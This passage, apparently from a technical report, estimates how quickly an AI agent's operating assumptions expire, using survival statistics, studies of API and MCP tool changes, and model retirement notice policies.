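Search engines had this problem early because their crawlers, the programs that download web pages, record a page only when they visit it. In *Crawling the Web*, a Stanford thesis supervised by Hector Garcia-Molina, Cho (2001) worked out a correction that estimates how often something changes. It is now named after both of them. Each version of the field list is a premise that lasts until the next change, so if the rate of change is constant, it is also the hazard for each version.

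If changes arrive at a constant rate λ and the checks are a time I apart, the chance that an interval contains no change is q = exp(−λI). Turning this round gives λ = −ln(q)/I. The share of checks that found no change is an estimate of q. With x changes found in n checks, Cho adds 0.5 to both parts of the fraction:

λ = −ln[(n − x + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)] / I

Without the added 0.5, the estimated rate would be infinite if every check found a change. Cho chose 0.5 because it removes most of the bias when changes are rare relative to checks.

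Suppose the company makes 12 monthly checks and finds a change in 3 of them. The naive estimate is 3 changes a year. The corrected estimate is −ln(9.5/12.5), or 0.27 a month, which is 3.3 a year. The formula also works for a group of premises. If the company checks 12 similar premises after one month and finds that 3 have expired, their hazard is again 0.27 a month.

The correction grows quickly when more of the checks find a change:

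| Checks that found a change, out of 12 | Naive rate per year | Corrected rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 15.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 38.6 |

The last row is hardly an estimate, because the result depends almost entirely on the added 0.5. It is mainly useful as a sign that the company should check more often.

Checking more times at the same interval does not correct the naive estimate, because the same fraction of changes still goes undetected. Cho calculates that the bias stays below 10% only if checks are about five times as frequent as changes. If a page changes weekly and a crawler visits every two weeks, the naive rate is on average 57% too low.

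Very frequent checks also have a drawback if their number is limited. Ten daily visits to a page that changes weekly cover only ten days, and the 95% range of the naive estimate extends one and a half times the true rate in either direction. With the corrected formula, the sampling error is smallest when the interval between checks is about one and a half times the average time between changes, or roughly ten days for such a page. That interval works well for estimating a rate from few checks, but it is too long for an agent that has to know about each change soon after it happens.

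Real checks are often irregular. In that case, λ is the solution of

Σ c / (exp(λc) − 1) = Σ u,

where the c are the lengths of the intervals in which a check found a change and the u are the lengths of the others. In Cho's example, a program looks at a page four times in 20 hours. It finds a change after intervals of 6 and 3 hours and no change after intervals of 4 and 7 hours. The equation gives 2.67 changes in 20 hours instead of the 2 that the program saw.

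Knowing the date of the last change removes most of the difficulty. Cho's estimator for this case divides the number of changes found, after a small correction, by a sum of times. Each check that found a change adds the time since the latest change, and every other check adds the whole interval since the previous check. For a page that changes weekly and gets five monthly visits, the bias is 43% without dates and less than 0.1% with them. The company should therefore record the date of the last edit with each check result when a vendor's documentation shows it. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020) continued this work with methods that revise the estimate after each new visit.

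### Hazards that change with age

All of these formulas except Kaplan–Meier assume a constant hazard. The Weibull curve relaxes that assumption with one extra number, the shape κ:

S(t) = exp[−(t/τ)^κ]

The scale τ is the age at which 37% of the premises are still true, and the half-life is τ(ln 2)^(1/κ). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. It falls with age if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With a scale of three years, the differences are large:

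| Shape κ | Expired in the first year | Expired in the third year, of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 17% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 11% | 43% |

A shape above 1 suits premises that tend to run for a set term, such as a three-year supply contract. Estimating the shape takes many more expiries than estimating a rate, and four approvers would be far too few.

A shape below 1 can appear even when no premise's risk of expiring changes with age, so it does not by itself show that premises become more secure as they get older. For example, this can happen when half of the premises in a class expire at a constant rate of 2 a year and the other half at a constant rate of 0.1 a year.

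| Years | Still true | Unstable premises among those left | Hazard of the class, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 52% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 42% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.3% | 0.11 |

The unstable premises expire first, so the ones that remain are mostly stable. A company that fitted a single rate to the first year would get about 0.69 a year and expect half of the remaining premises to expire in the second year, but only about a fifth would.

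If the company can tell the two kinds apart, it should split the class, and a premise's age then adds no further information about the risk. If it can't, the age of a premise is useful evidence about which kind it is. Cho uses the same reasoning to sort web pages. If a page is equally likely to be one that changes weekly on average or one that changes monthly, and it has changed by a visit five days later, the probability that it is a weekly page rises from 50% to 77%.

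Ord uses mixtures of this kind to explain the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time left. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers, set in Lindy's delicatessen. In the broad version, the expected remaining life grows with age. In the narrow version, it equals the age, so a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for another forty. Writers differ on whether "expected" refers to the average or the median, and the two can't both always equal the age. If the average remaining life always equals the age, the survival curve falls in inverse proportion to the square of the age. If the median does, the curve falls in inverse proportion to the age itself.

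Nassim Taleb, who popularised the effect, took it as a sign of robustness and described such things as ageing in reverse. Ord shows that it needs no growing robustness. Suppose a fact has a constant hazard, but nobody knows which, and every value between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely. The chance that it survives to age t is then

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt),

which soon comes close to 1/(Kt). From then on, doubling the age halves the chance of survival, so the median remaining life equals the age. Every extra year of survival is evidence against the high rates, while the fact itself stays as fragile as it always was. The effect can even appear when the hazard of each fact rises, provided that it rises only as a power of time. It disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades if the rate can't be arbitrarily close to zero. In the two-part mixture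 above, for example, the hazard levels off at 0.1 and the remaining life stops growing.

### When only the present age is known

Sometimes the company has no reference class and knows only the age of the one fact it cares about. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this situation in *Nature* in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes a story about Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If so, the Wall would last for another one third to three times its current age, or between two years and eight months and 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit, which was within that range.

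Under the general rule, a thing of age t lasts at least Y × t longer with probability 1/(1 + Y). It has an even chance of lasting as long again, and a 95% chance of lasting between 1/39 and 39 times its current age longer. If the bank has accepted the agent's sign-in method for six years, the rule gives a 14% chance that the bank stops accepting it within a year. The 95% range for the remaining time is eight weeks to 234 years.

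Caves, a physicist, objected that the rule cannot be universal, and gave cases where someone knows more than a thing's age. The rule gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living beyond 150. If a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes, the rule gives a two in three chance that it will run for at least 10 more, although it will certainly run for exactly 10.

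Caves (2008) raises a deeper objection, to the argument itself, in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*. He accepts that a visit at a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's lifetime, but only before the visitor learns the thing's age. Once the age t is known, the chance of lasting a further Y × t is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), which depends entirely on prior beliefs about lifetimes. This formula agrees with Gott's for only one particular prior, so Caves would reserve Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale.

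Philosophers have criticized Gott's argument more than its conclusion. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in the details but defend the idea that greater age often makes a longer future more likely. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, had called the argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note to that paper saying that he now thought Gott was mostly right where there is no other information. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) also judges the arguments flawed, but accepts one of Gott's conclusions as plausible and mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule.

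The rule has done well in tests. Gott listed the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their 95% ranges. He later found that 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power that day fell within their ranges, with one case still open. These results are less impressive than they look. Ord shows that if someone guesses at random moments that things will last as long again as they already have, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the true survival curve. Even for human lives, where the rule makes little sense, Gott found that 96% of people should die within its 95% ranges. The estimates are well calibrated, but individual ones can be very far off.

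Even a crude reference class can improve on the rule. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. Caves calculates that the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas treating them as one of thirty equal clubs gave 26%. Their win in 2005 can't settle which forecast was better, but the second included relevant knowledge that was missing from the first.

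The rule has a further weakness when applied to a deployment, because the moment of observation is seldom random. A company often adopts a model version because it is new. Two weeks after the release, the rule would give even odds that the version disappears within another two weeks, although few providers would withdraw a model that fast. The rule is better suited to an old, undocumented arrangement that the company finds by chance, and even then the company should use a record of similar cases instead as soon as someone finds one.

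### Lifetimes by kind of content

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, applied survival analysis to many kinds of stored facts to help software that retrieves them from a database judge which are still current. For one dataset, Karhade sampled 50 revisions of each of 107 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from DNA to NATO, and followed 11,157 pieces of content through them. A piece's life ended when a later revision contained a version that differed enough in meaning, according to a numerical measure of text similarity.

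| Kind of content | Median lifetime reported | Share replaced during the record |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 7,358 days | 0% |
| Fields in the summary box | 3,650 days | 37% |
| Section summaries | 93 days | 65% |
| Opening sentences | 43 days | 92% |

The order is believable, but the medians are affected by censoring. The 7,358 days for category labels is presumably how long the record had followed them. It can't be how long they last, because none was ever replaced. The other medians probably also treat the age of still-current content as a complete lifetime, which makes them too short.

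Karhade's fitted Weibull curves can be used to check this, because the fitting method does treat current content as censored. The study also grouped the content by how it behaved over time and gave a scale and shape for six of the groups. The last column below shows the half-life calculated from each group's scale and shape.

| Group | Share replaced | Median lifetime reported | Half-life from the Weibull curve |
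|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 90% | 48 days | 64 days |
| Main article content | 81% | 80 days | 193 days |
| Moderately volatile content | 70% | 41 days | 304 days |
| Reference material | 67% | 95 days | 603 days |
| Slow-changing content | 61% | 262 days | 838 days |
| Highly volatile content | 56% | 63 days | 1,343 days |

The two figures nearly agree where 90% of the content had been replaced, and differ twentyfold where 44% was still current. Ignoring censoring would produce this pattern. But the Weibull half-lives may be too long. Karhade's formula adds a separate survival term each time a piece of content is re-confirmed, so content that reappears unchanged in ten revisions counts as ten survivals instead of one. The Weibull curves are also a rough fit, and the log-normal, another standard curve, fitted all six groups better. The true half-lives could lie between the two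 columns, but we can't tell where from the published results.

These lifetimes also measure how long text lasts. If an editor rewrites an opening sentence, the old one counts as expired even if the new one reports the same facts, and most edits to the footballers' entries in Wikidata reflected no change in the world. Sampling only 50 revisions makes lifetimes look longer, because it misses changes that were made and undone between two samples. None of these lifetimes should be used as an estimate of how long a premise stays true.

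The second set of data covered 1,163 patients from Synthea, a program that generates artificial medical records. The median lifetime was 7,723 days for lasting conditions such as obesity, 365 days for blood pressure and medication, and one day for some blood counts. These figures reflect the rules of the simulator. The 365 days appear to be the gap between yearly visits, when a new reading replaces the old one, and are probably a poor measure of how quickly blood pressure changes.

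Karhade's most general finding is that the hazard nearly always falls with age. The Weibull shape was between 0.17 and 0.35 in all six Wikipedia groups and between 0.26 and 0.64 in nine of the ten groups of patient data. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, at 1.48, which makes sense because a course of treatment has a planned end, though that group had only 64 records. The result does not depend on the Weibull curve, because the log-normal hazard also falls after an early peak.

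A falling hazard in a group doesn't mean that single facts become safer. For the study's third set of data, Karhade generated 118,247 artificial records with known shapes. One group, which stood for facts such as a patient's current treatment, had a shape of 1.2, so its hazard rose with age. Curves fitted separately to three settings, such as aggressive and stable disease, had shapes between 1.15 and 1.24. A single curve fitted to all three together had a shape of 0.90, so the hazard seemed to fall. Mixing could therefore explain at least part of the pattern in the Wikipedia data, where each group combines content from many different articles. The fits also have errors, since a group with a true shape of 0.8 came out at 1.03.

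Karhade also tested what happens when retrieval software discounts every fact at the same rate as it ages. In an example about a patient with skin cancer, a genetic mutation recorded 160 days ago keeps 17% of its weight under a single time scale of 90 days. The mutation ranks below blood pressure readings more than 100 days old, even though it is still present and the readings became useless within days.

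In a test with 200 queries on the artificial records, software that ignored age scored 0.274, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the current facts. Using one rate for all facts lowered the score to 0.015. Separate rates for each kind of fact raised it to 0.241, and further adjustments for setting and individual raised it to 0.260. The most detailed model therefore scored slightly worse than ignoring age, although it was slightly ahead on the share of current facts among the first five results. The test gives strong evidence against using one rate for all facts, but only weak evidence that estimating many rates is worth the effort.

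## Software interfaces and agent tools

Premises 2 to 5 of the invoice agent are about application programming interfaces (APIs), the agreed forms in which one program calls another. The company's control over such a premise depends on where the software runs. If the document reader is a library installed on the company's own computer, the company can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but if the reader is a web service, the vendor decides when the old version stops working.

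### How an interface ends

When a provider retires an interface in an orderly way, it deprecates the interface, offers a replacement, and shuts the old one down after a notice period. Some providers also schedule brownouts, short planned outages before the shutdown. Customers who missed the announcement then see their calls fail for an hour or so while they still have time to switch. But an agent that retries until a call succeeds can hide a brownout from its owner.

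A web service can also warn callers in its replies. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) defines a header, a line of machine-readable information sent with a reply, that tells the caller the provider has deprecated the resource or is going to. The reply can include a link to details of the plan. A separate header, Sunset, gives the expected shutdown date. These headers would be good signposts for the invoice agent if the bank sends them and the company's software reads them.

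For libraries, the usual signal is the version number. Under semantic versioning, a number such as 4.2.5 has a major, a minor and a patch part. Developers raise the major number when old calls may fail, the minor number when they add features that leave old calls working, and the patch number when they only fix bugs. Versions that start with 0 may change in any way at any time. The scheme relies on developers following it, and they can break old calls by mistake in a minor or patch release.

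Providers of web interfaces used to give little warning of breaking changes. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) compared successive versions of 212 web interfaces from a public directory downloaded in 2019. It found 251 versions that changed or removed something existing programs might use. In 219 of these (87.3%), the previous version had marked nothing as deprecated. The share of changes without a proper warning was probably higher, because the study counted any deprecation in the previous version as a warning, even if it concerned something else.

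They also looked at 219 interfaces that did contain deprecations (the same number by coincidence), and 214 of these never gave a removal time. Only three sent a warning to the calling program, through a header or an error message, so the owners of the other 216 had to rely on people reading documentation, release notes or blogs.

The 87.3% is not a rate of expiry, because 102 of the 133 interfaces with breaking changes belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure generally has callers name a dated version in each request, so a program that names the old version can keep working after a new one appears. The program's premise expires when Microsoft shuts the old version down, which the study did not measure. The data also predate the standard Deprecation header by more than five years, and practice may have improved since.

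Java libraries have a better record. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) examined 119,879 upgrades in Maven Central, their main public store, and found that 83.4% complied with semantic versioning. Of the non-major releases, 20.1% contained a change that could break a caller, though this share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries, mainly because most programs never called the parts that had changed. A narrow premise such as "the function that reads the total still works" therefore expires far less often than "the library is unchanged".

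The chance of a breaking change within a year depends on both the rate per release and the number of releases. If a library has twelve minor releases a year and each has a 16% chance of containing a breaking change, the chance of at least one in a year is 88%. Some packages are released much more often. *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (Decan, Mens and Constantinou, 2018) found a median of one to five days between releases on npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. The study excluded packages without a recent update, so the typical package is released less often. Developers can guard against breaking changes by limiting which versions their software accepts, but they then fall behind. From 2015 onwards, releases that lagged behind their dependencies did so by seven to nine months on average.

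Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies and concluded that developers routinely violate semantic versioning, so version numbers remain an unreliable guide to breaking changes. Detection tools accurately identify changes to the form of an interface, such as a removed field, but miss many changes in behaviour. The Maven study could not detect changes in behaviour either, because it tested only whether compiled programs still fit the library. Indirect dependencies, the packages that a program's own packages rely on, were the largest source of breaks in the review, and an agent's owner may not know about them.

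### Agent tools and the notice their users get

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. For each tool, it publishes a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The model uses this information to choose which tool to call and how to call it. Changing a description can therefore change what an agent does, even if the tool's code stays the same.

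An owner who waits for notice before re-checking an MCP tool will seldom get any. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, reports that the protocol's maintainers allow at least twelve months between deprecating a feature of MCP and removing it, but that no policy covers changes to tool names and descriptions. The public MCP registry, where anyone can list a server, lets publishers mark a server as deprecated, but it has no field for an end date and no way to deprecate a single tool. About 1.5% of the 20,359 servers Lane counted there had ever used the deprecation mark. Among 369 code repositories for companies' own servers, only one mentioned a sunset in its introductory file.

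The protocol between agent and server is one of a deployment's premises. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake between the two and the sessions that kept track of a conversation. Both had been part of the November 2025 specification, eight months earlier. An agent built for the older version now depends on its servers continuing to support that version.

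Some people doubt that agents need stable interfaces at all, because a model can work out how to use a changed tool, much as a person does with a redesigned website. Lane agrees that agents can handle small changes of form, such as a field renamed from "qty" to "quantity", but he expects them to cope worse than people with new prices, usage limits or permissions. A person complains to someone about such a change, while an agent may keep retrying or quietly deliver less.

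In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope with changed tools. They took 123 real MCP servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model alter the code in up to five rounds, copying the kinds of change they had seen in real servers. The alterations were meant to preserve the original functions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and the altered servers, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. Nine of the twelve did worse after five rounds, including the three with the highest original scores.

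| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Changes that count as harmless under semantic versioning lowered scores the most. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally requested all trains between the two cities and got a perfect grade. After a new description included a note that another tool provided station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched only one pair of stations, and got a 5.

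The models had no memory of the original tools, so these losses show that the altered tools were harder to use, not what happens when an agent relies on outdated knowledge. A deployment whose written instructions still describe the old tools could lose more. Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 real older versions of servers, and the three strongest models scored 4% to 12% lower than on current versions. That supports the simulation to some extent, but the older versions may have been less capable. The models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may adapt better.

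### Servers that stop answering

Liu and colleagues also monitored 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers. They tested each one weekly for three months. In week 1, 72.7% were available, and in week 12, 52.0%. Those two measurements are eleven weeks apart, so under a constant hazard the rate is

−ln(0.520/0.727)/11 = 0.030 a week,

which gives a half-life of about 23 weeks.

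This half-life is a rough guide at best, because the two percentages describe net availability, and a survival curve has to follow the same servers throughout. About 1,359 servers were available in week 1 and 972 in week 12. If 100 of the 972 were down in week 1 and came back later, then only 872 of the original 1,359 were still available in week 12, and the half-life was about 17 weeks. The published percentages don't show how many servers returned.

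Temporary outages cause the opposite error. A server that fails one weekly test may be back the next day, in which case the premise that it exists has not expired. More than a quarter of the servers were unavailable in the first week, before the study could have observed any decline. Many of the failures were "Bad Request" errors, in which a server answers but rejects the form of the request, so an agent with updated software might still have got through.

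The choice of servers matters even more than these corrections. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, scanned the open internet for MCP servers and confirmed 464 on 21 July. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) were gone, which the same conversion turns into a half-life of about four days. Many of these servers probably existed only for a single job or session, so the figure is useless for a vendor's permanent service. Curated lists are unrepresentative in the other direction. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found 48.8% of randomly drawn servers fit for inclusion in its analysis, compared with 66.7% of a curated set.

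### Changes in what servers advertise

A server can keep running while its tools change. Liu and colleagues traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had changed or disappeared by the latest. They classed 32.5% as modified and 22.1% as deprecated, by which they seem to mean removed. The 54.6% figure can't be converted into a half-life because the time between first and latest versions varied by server. A modification could also be as small as a reworded description.

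Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the public registry in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had done so while keeping every identifier the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host while its name in the registry stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user who had already installed the server would not be notified, and a hostile takeover would look the same.

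The 40.6% could be too high or too low as a measure of silent change. The census counted every rewritten description, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake. But it could not detect changes in what the tools accept or do, because the registry holds no tool definitions.

Kraishan also reports a median of 0 days from a server's first publication to its first change. He concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed that day. But he calculated the median only among servers that did change. It says as little about the shelf life of a typical server as the average age at death of people who died in infancy says about life expectancy. His other figures make it possible to estimate the share of larger groups that had changed:

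| Group | Changed on the first day | Changed within 6.5 days | Changed by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that changed | at least 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Servers with several versions | at least 26% | 38% | 51% |
| All servers | at least 11% | 16% | 21% |

The last two rows understate the share of servers that had changed by each age, because a server that joined the registry the day before the census counts as unchanged. They are therefore still not survival curves, but they do show that most first changes came within a week of publication, when publishers were probably still correcting their entries. A company that adopts a server six months after publication avoids those early changes, so it needs the rate for older servers.

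The best available survival data come from *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026). Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, followed the servers present at a given date, and counted how many had records that changed in any way by later dates. Bharti then compared the result with a common shortcut, which compounds the share of records that change on a typical day (1.47%).

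| Days | Changed, according to the shortcut | Changed, as measured | Newly changed, of those left at the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 60 | 59% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 89 | 73% | 19.1% | 3.4% |

The shortcut implies a half-life of 47 days, but four fifths of the records were unchanged after 89 days. It fails because it treats every change as happening to a different server. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, and the other three quarters never changed. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. Anyone who estimates a rate from a changelog can make the same mistake by dividing the number of changes by the number of servers.

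The last column suggests that the hazard falls with time, as it does in a mixture of stable and unstable premises. Bharti could follow only the earliest groups of servers for the full 89 days, so this decline is less certain than the 30-day figure. Three groups that did not overlap in time gave 30-day figures of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%.

The server's short description in the registry changed much less often than the rest of the record. It changed for 3.3% of servers in 30 days and 6.9% in 89 days. This description has at most 100 characters and is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads. Bharti did not observe the tool descriptions or how any tool behaved.

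### Silent changes

The clearest example of a silent change involves GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. Its MCP server has a tool called create_repository. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) called it with only a name for the new repository. Version 1.3.0 sends GitHub a request for a public repository, which anyone can read, and version 1.4.0 sends a request for a private one. Both versions accept the call without an error. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference by intercepting the requests, so they created no real repositories.

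The danger in this case arises when a model reads the description from version 1.4.0, correctly leaves out the privacy setting, and then an older, less safe copy of the server carries out the call. This can happen when an operator reverses a faulty upgrade or temporarily runs both versions side by side. In a test with two old and two new copies, every call written for the new version that reached an old copy requested a public repository. When the call explicitly set the repository to private, both versions applied that setting.

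In the GitHub case, the tool's published description changed along with its behaviour, so a program that compared descriptions could have flagged the change. Kim and Kang found other cases in which the relevant description stayed the same. In read-only mode, one release of DBHub, a database tool, accepted a call that changed data, and a later release refused the same call. These cases show that silent changes occur in widely available software, but not how often, because Kim and Kang went looking for them.

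The invoice agent could have the same problem with its ledger. Suppose the vendor changes the meaning of a missing tax code from "standard rate" to "exempt". The ledger would still accept every entry, so premise 3 would remain true as written, but the accounts would be wrong. The company could add a premise about the default, but stating the tax code in every entry would be better because the agent would no longer depend on the default.

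An update can also give an agent new powers without breaking existing calls. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages and found 1,197 changes to the inputs of existing tools. Of these changes, 580 kept every old call valid, but 412 of those 580 also allowed something new. For example, Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, began to let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the commands. A list of permitted commands that a company wrote for one shell may not be safe in another.

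The premise that expires here is that the agent has no way to choose the shell. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 changes added or widened an input with this kind of power, such as control over where data goes or how a command runs. The changes were concentrated in a few packages, so the count is weak evidence about the average server. Of eight products examined that connect agents to tools, none of the six whose behaviour was clear asked users for fresh approval after a tool's inputs widened.

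Fixing the version number prevents some of these surprises, but not all. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over 77 days, with each server held at a fixed version. Seven tools changed their responses beyond their normal variation. Three belonged to a weather service, whose answers are supposed to change. One recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted steadily until, by day 55, they had nothing in common with the original ones. The last three changed only the wording of their error messages, after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same version numbers. The likely cause was an input-checking library, an indirect dependency whose version nobody had fixed.

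So perhaps four of the seven changes would matter to a deployment, and three of those only if its software reads error messages. The sample is also small and selected, and 18 of the tools returned only errors from the start. Still, the documentation tool shows why the premise record should include a test of behaviour as well as the version number. For premise 2, the company could send the document reader the same sample invoice every week and compare the totals.

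### Rates by type of interface

None of these studies measured how often an established vendor withdraws an interface that paying customers use, which the company needs to know for premises 3 and 4. The vendor's own changelog is a better source. If the vendor dropped two of the ledger's formats in the past five years, the rate is 0.4 a year and the half-life is 1.7 years, although with only two events the 95% range for the rate is 0.05 to 1.4 a year. The published rates below can be a starting point for interfaces that have no such history.

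| Type of interface | Usable rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Java library, minor or patch release (Ochoa and colleagues) | 16% of releases in 2018 contained a breaking change | Per release, and leaves out changes in behaviour; most programs don't use the part that breaks |
| Web interface, new version with breaking changes (Yasmin and colleagues) | 13% came after a version with any deprecation | Measures warning, not lifetime; mostly Azure, from 2019 |
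| Remote MCP server on a hosting platform (Liu and colleagues) | Half-life of about 23 weeks | Net availability; mixes returns and temporary outages with real endings |
| MCP server found by scanning the internet (*Exposed by Design*) | 42% gone in three days | Many were probably temporary by design |
| MCP registry record, any field (Bharti) | 11.9% changed in 30 days, 19.1% in 89 | Counts trivial edits; the hazard seems to fall, so longer forecasts need care |
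| MCP registry description (Bharti) | 3.3% changed in 30 days, 6.9% in 89 | Says nothing about the tools themselves |
| Tool inputs, official MCP servers (Ameur and colleagues) | 24 changes that could break an old call in 337 updates | Per update; few packages |
| Tool inputs, popular third-party MCP servers (Ameur and colleagues) | 593 such changes in 228 updates | A few servers with many tools can dominate the count |
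| Behaviour of an MCP tool at a fixed version (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | 7 of 59 tools changed in 77 days | Small, selected sample; three were weather tools |

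## AI models and the platforms that serve them

Premise 1 of the invoice agent is that requests go to the model version the company tested. It has the best public record of the ten premises. The large providers publish the dates on which they release and withdraw models, so an owner can calculate how long past models were available and can often look up the end date of the version in use. The premise becomes false if the provider shuts the version down or redirects requests to a different model. A redirect doesn't necessarily cause an error, so the agent may run for months on a model that nobody at the company has tested.

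### Notice policies

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as its programming models. Notice for previews may be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for every publicly released model and gives active models a date before which Anthropic doesn't plan to retire them. Google has given stable models "earliest" shutdown dates about a year after release. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how developers respond to withdrawals, reports that Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews.

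The announcements can be used to work out how much notice customers actually got. Google's are in its release notes and, for November and December 2026, in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces them.

| Provider and class | Promised minimum | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5 and o3: 6 months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
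| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generators | 3 months | GPT-5.3 Codex: 6 months; GPT Image 2: 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: 88 days |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Last six announcements: 60 to 62 days |
| Google, stable | "Earliest" dates for some models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days; Gemini 3.7 Flash: no warning in the release notes |
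| Google, previews | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |

OpenAI's policy seems to entitle users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to six months' notice of a shutdown, because these models are neither previews nor specialised variants. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut them down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its page gives no reason for the shorter notice.

The policies also change. In 2024, Anthropic promised in its *Model Deprecations* at least six months' notice and a guaranteed period of at least a year from launch. It gave about six months' notice for the models it deprecated in the first half of 2025. That August, it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 76 days, although it had released the model under the older promise. OpenAI made a similar change. In August 2026, the three-month class in its *Deprecations* did not mention image generators, and OpenAI had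 given six months' notice for the previous group of them. By November, it had added image generators to the class, and it gave three months' notice for GPT Image 2. A company that relies on a notice period should therefore record it as a separate premise.

GPT Image 2 also shows that a recommended replacement may not last long. OpenAI had named it as the successor to GPT Image 1, which was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, but deprecated GPT Image 2 eighteen days after that date.

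### How long models have lasted

The next table shows the lifetimes of 20 general-purpose text models as of 5 December 2026. It includes the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January and August 2025, except previews and specialised variants. If a model's identifier contains a date, its lifetime is counted from that date. A plus sign means that the provider still serves the model, so its lifetime is censored.

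| Provider | Model | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 15.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 15.8 |
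| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 Jul 2025 | No date announced | 16.5+ |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 (redirected) | 17.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 7 Aug 2025 | Due 11 Dec 2026 | 15.9+ |
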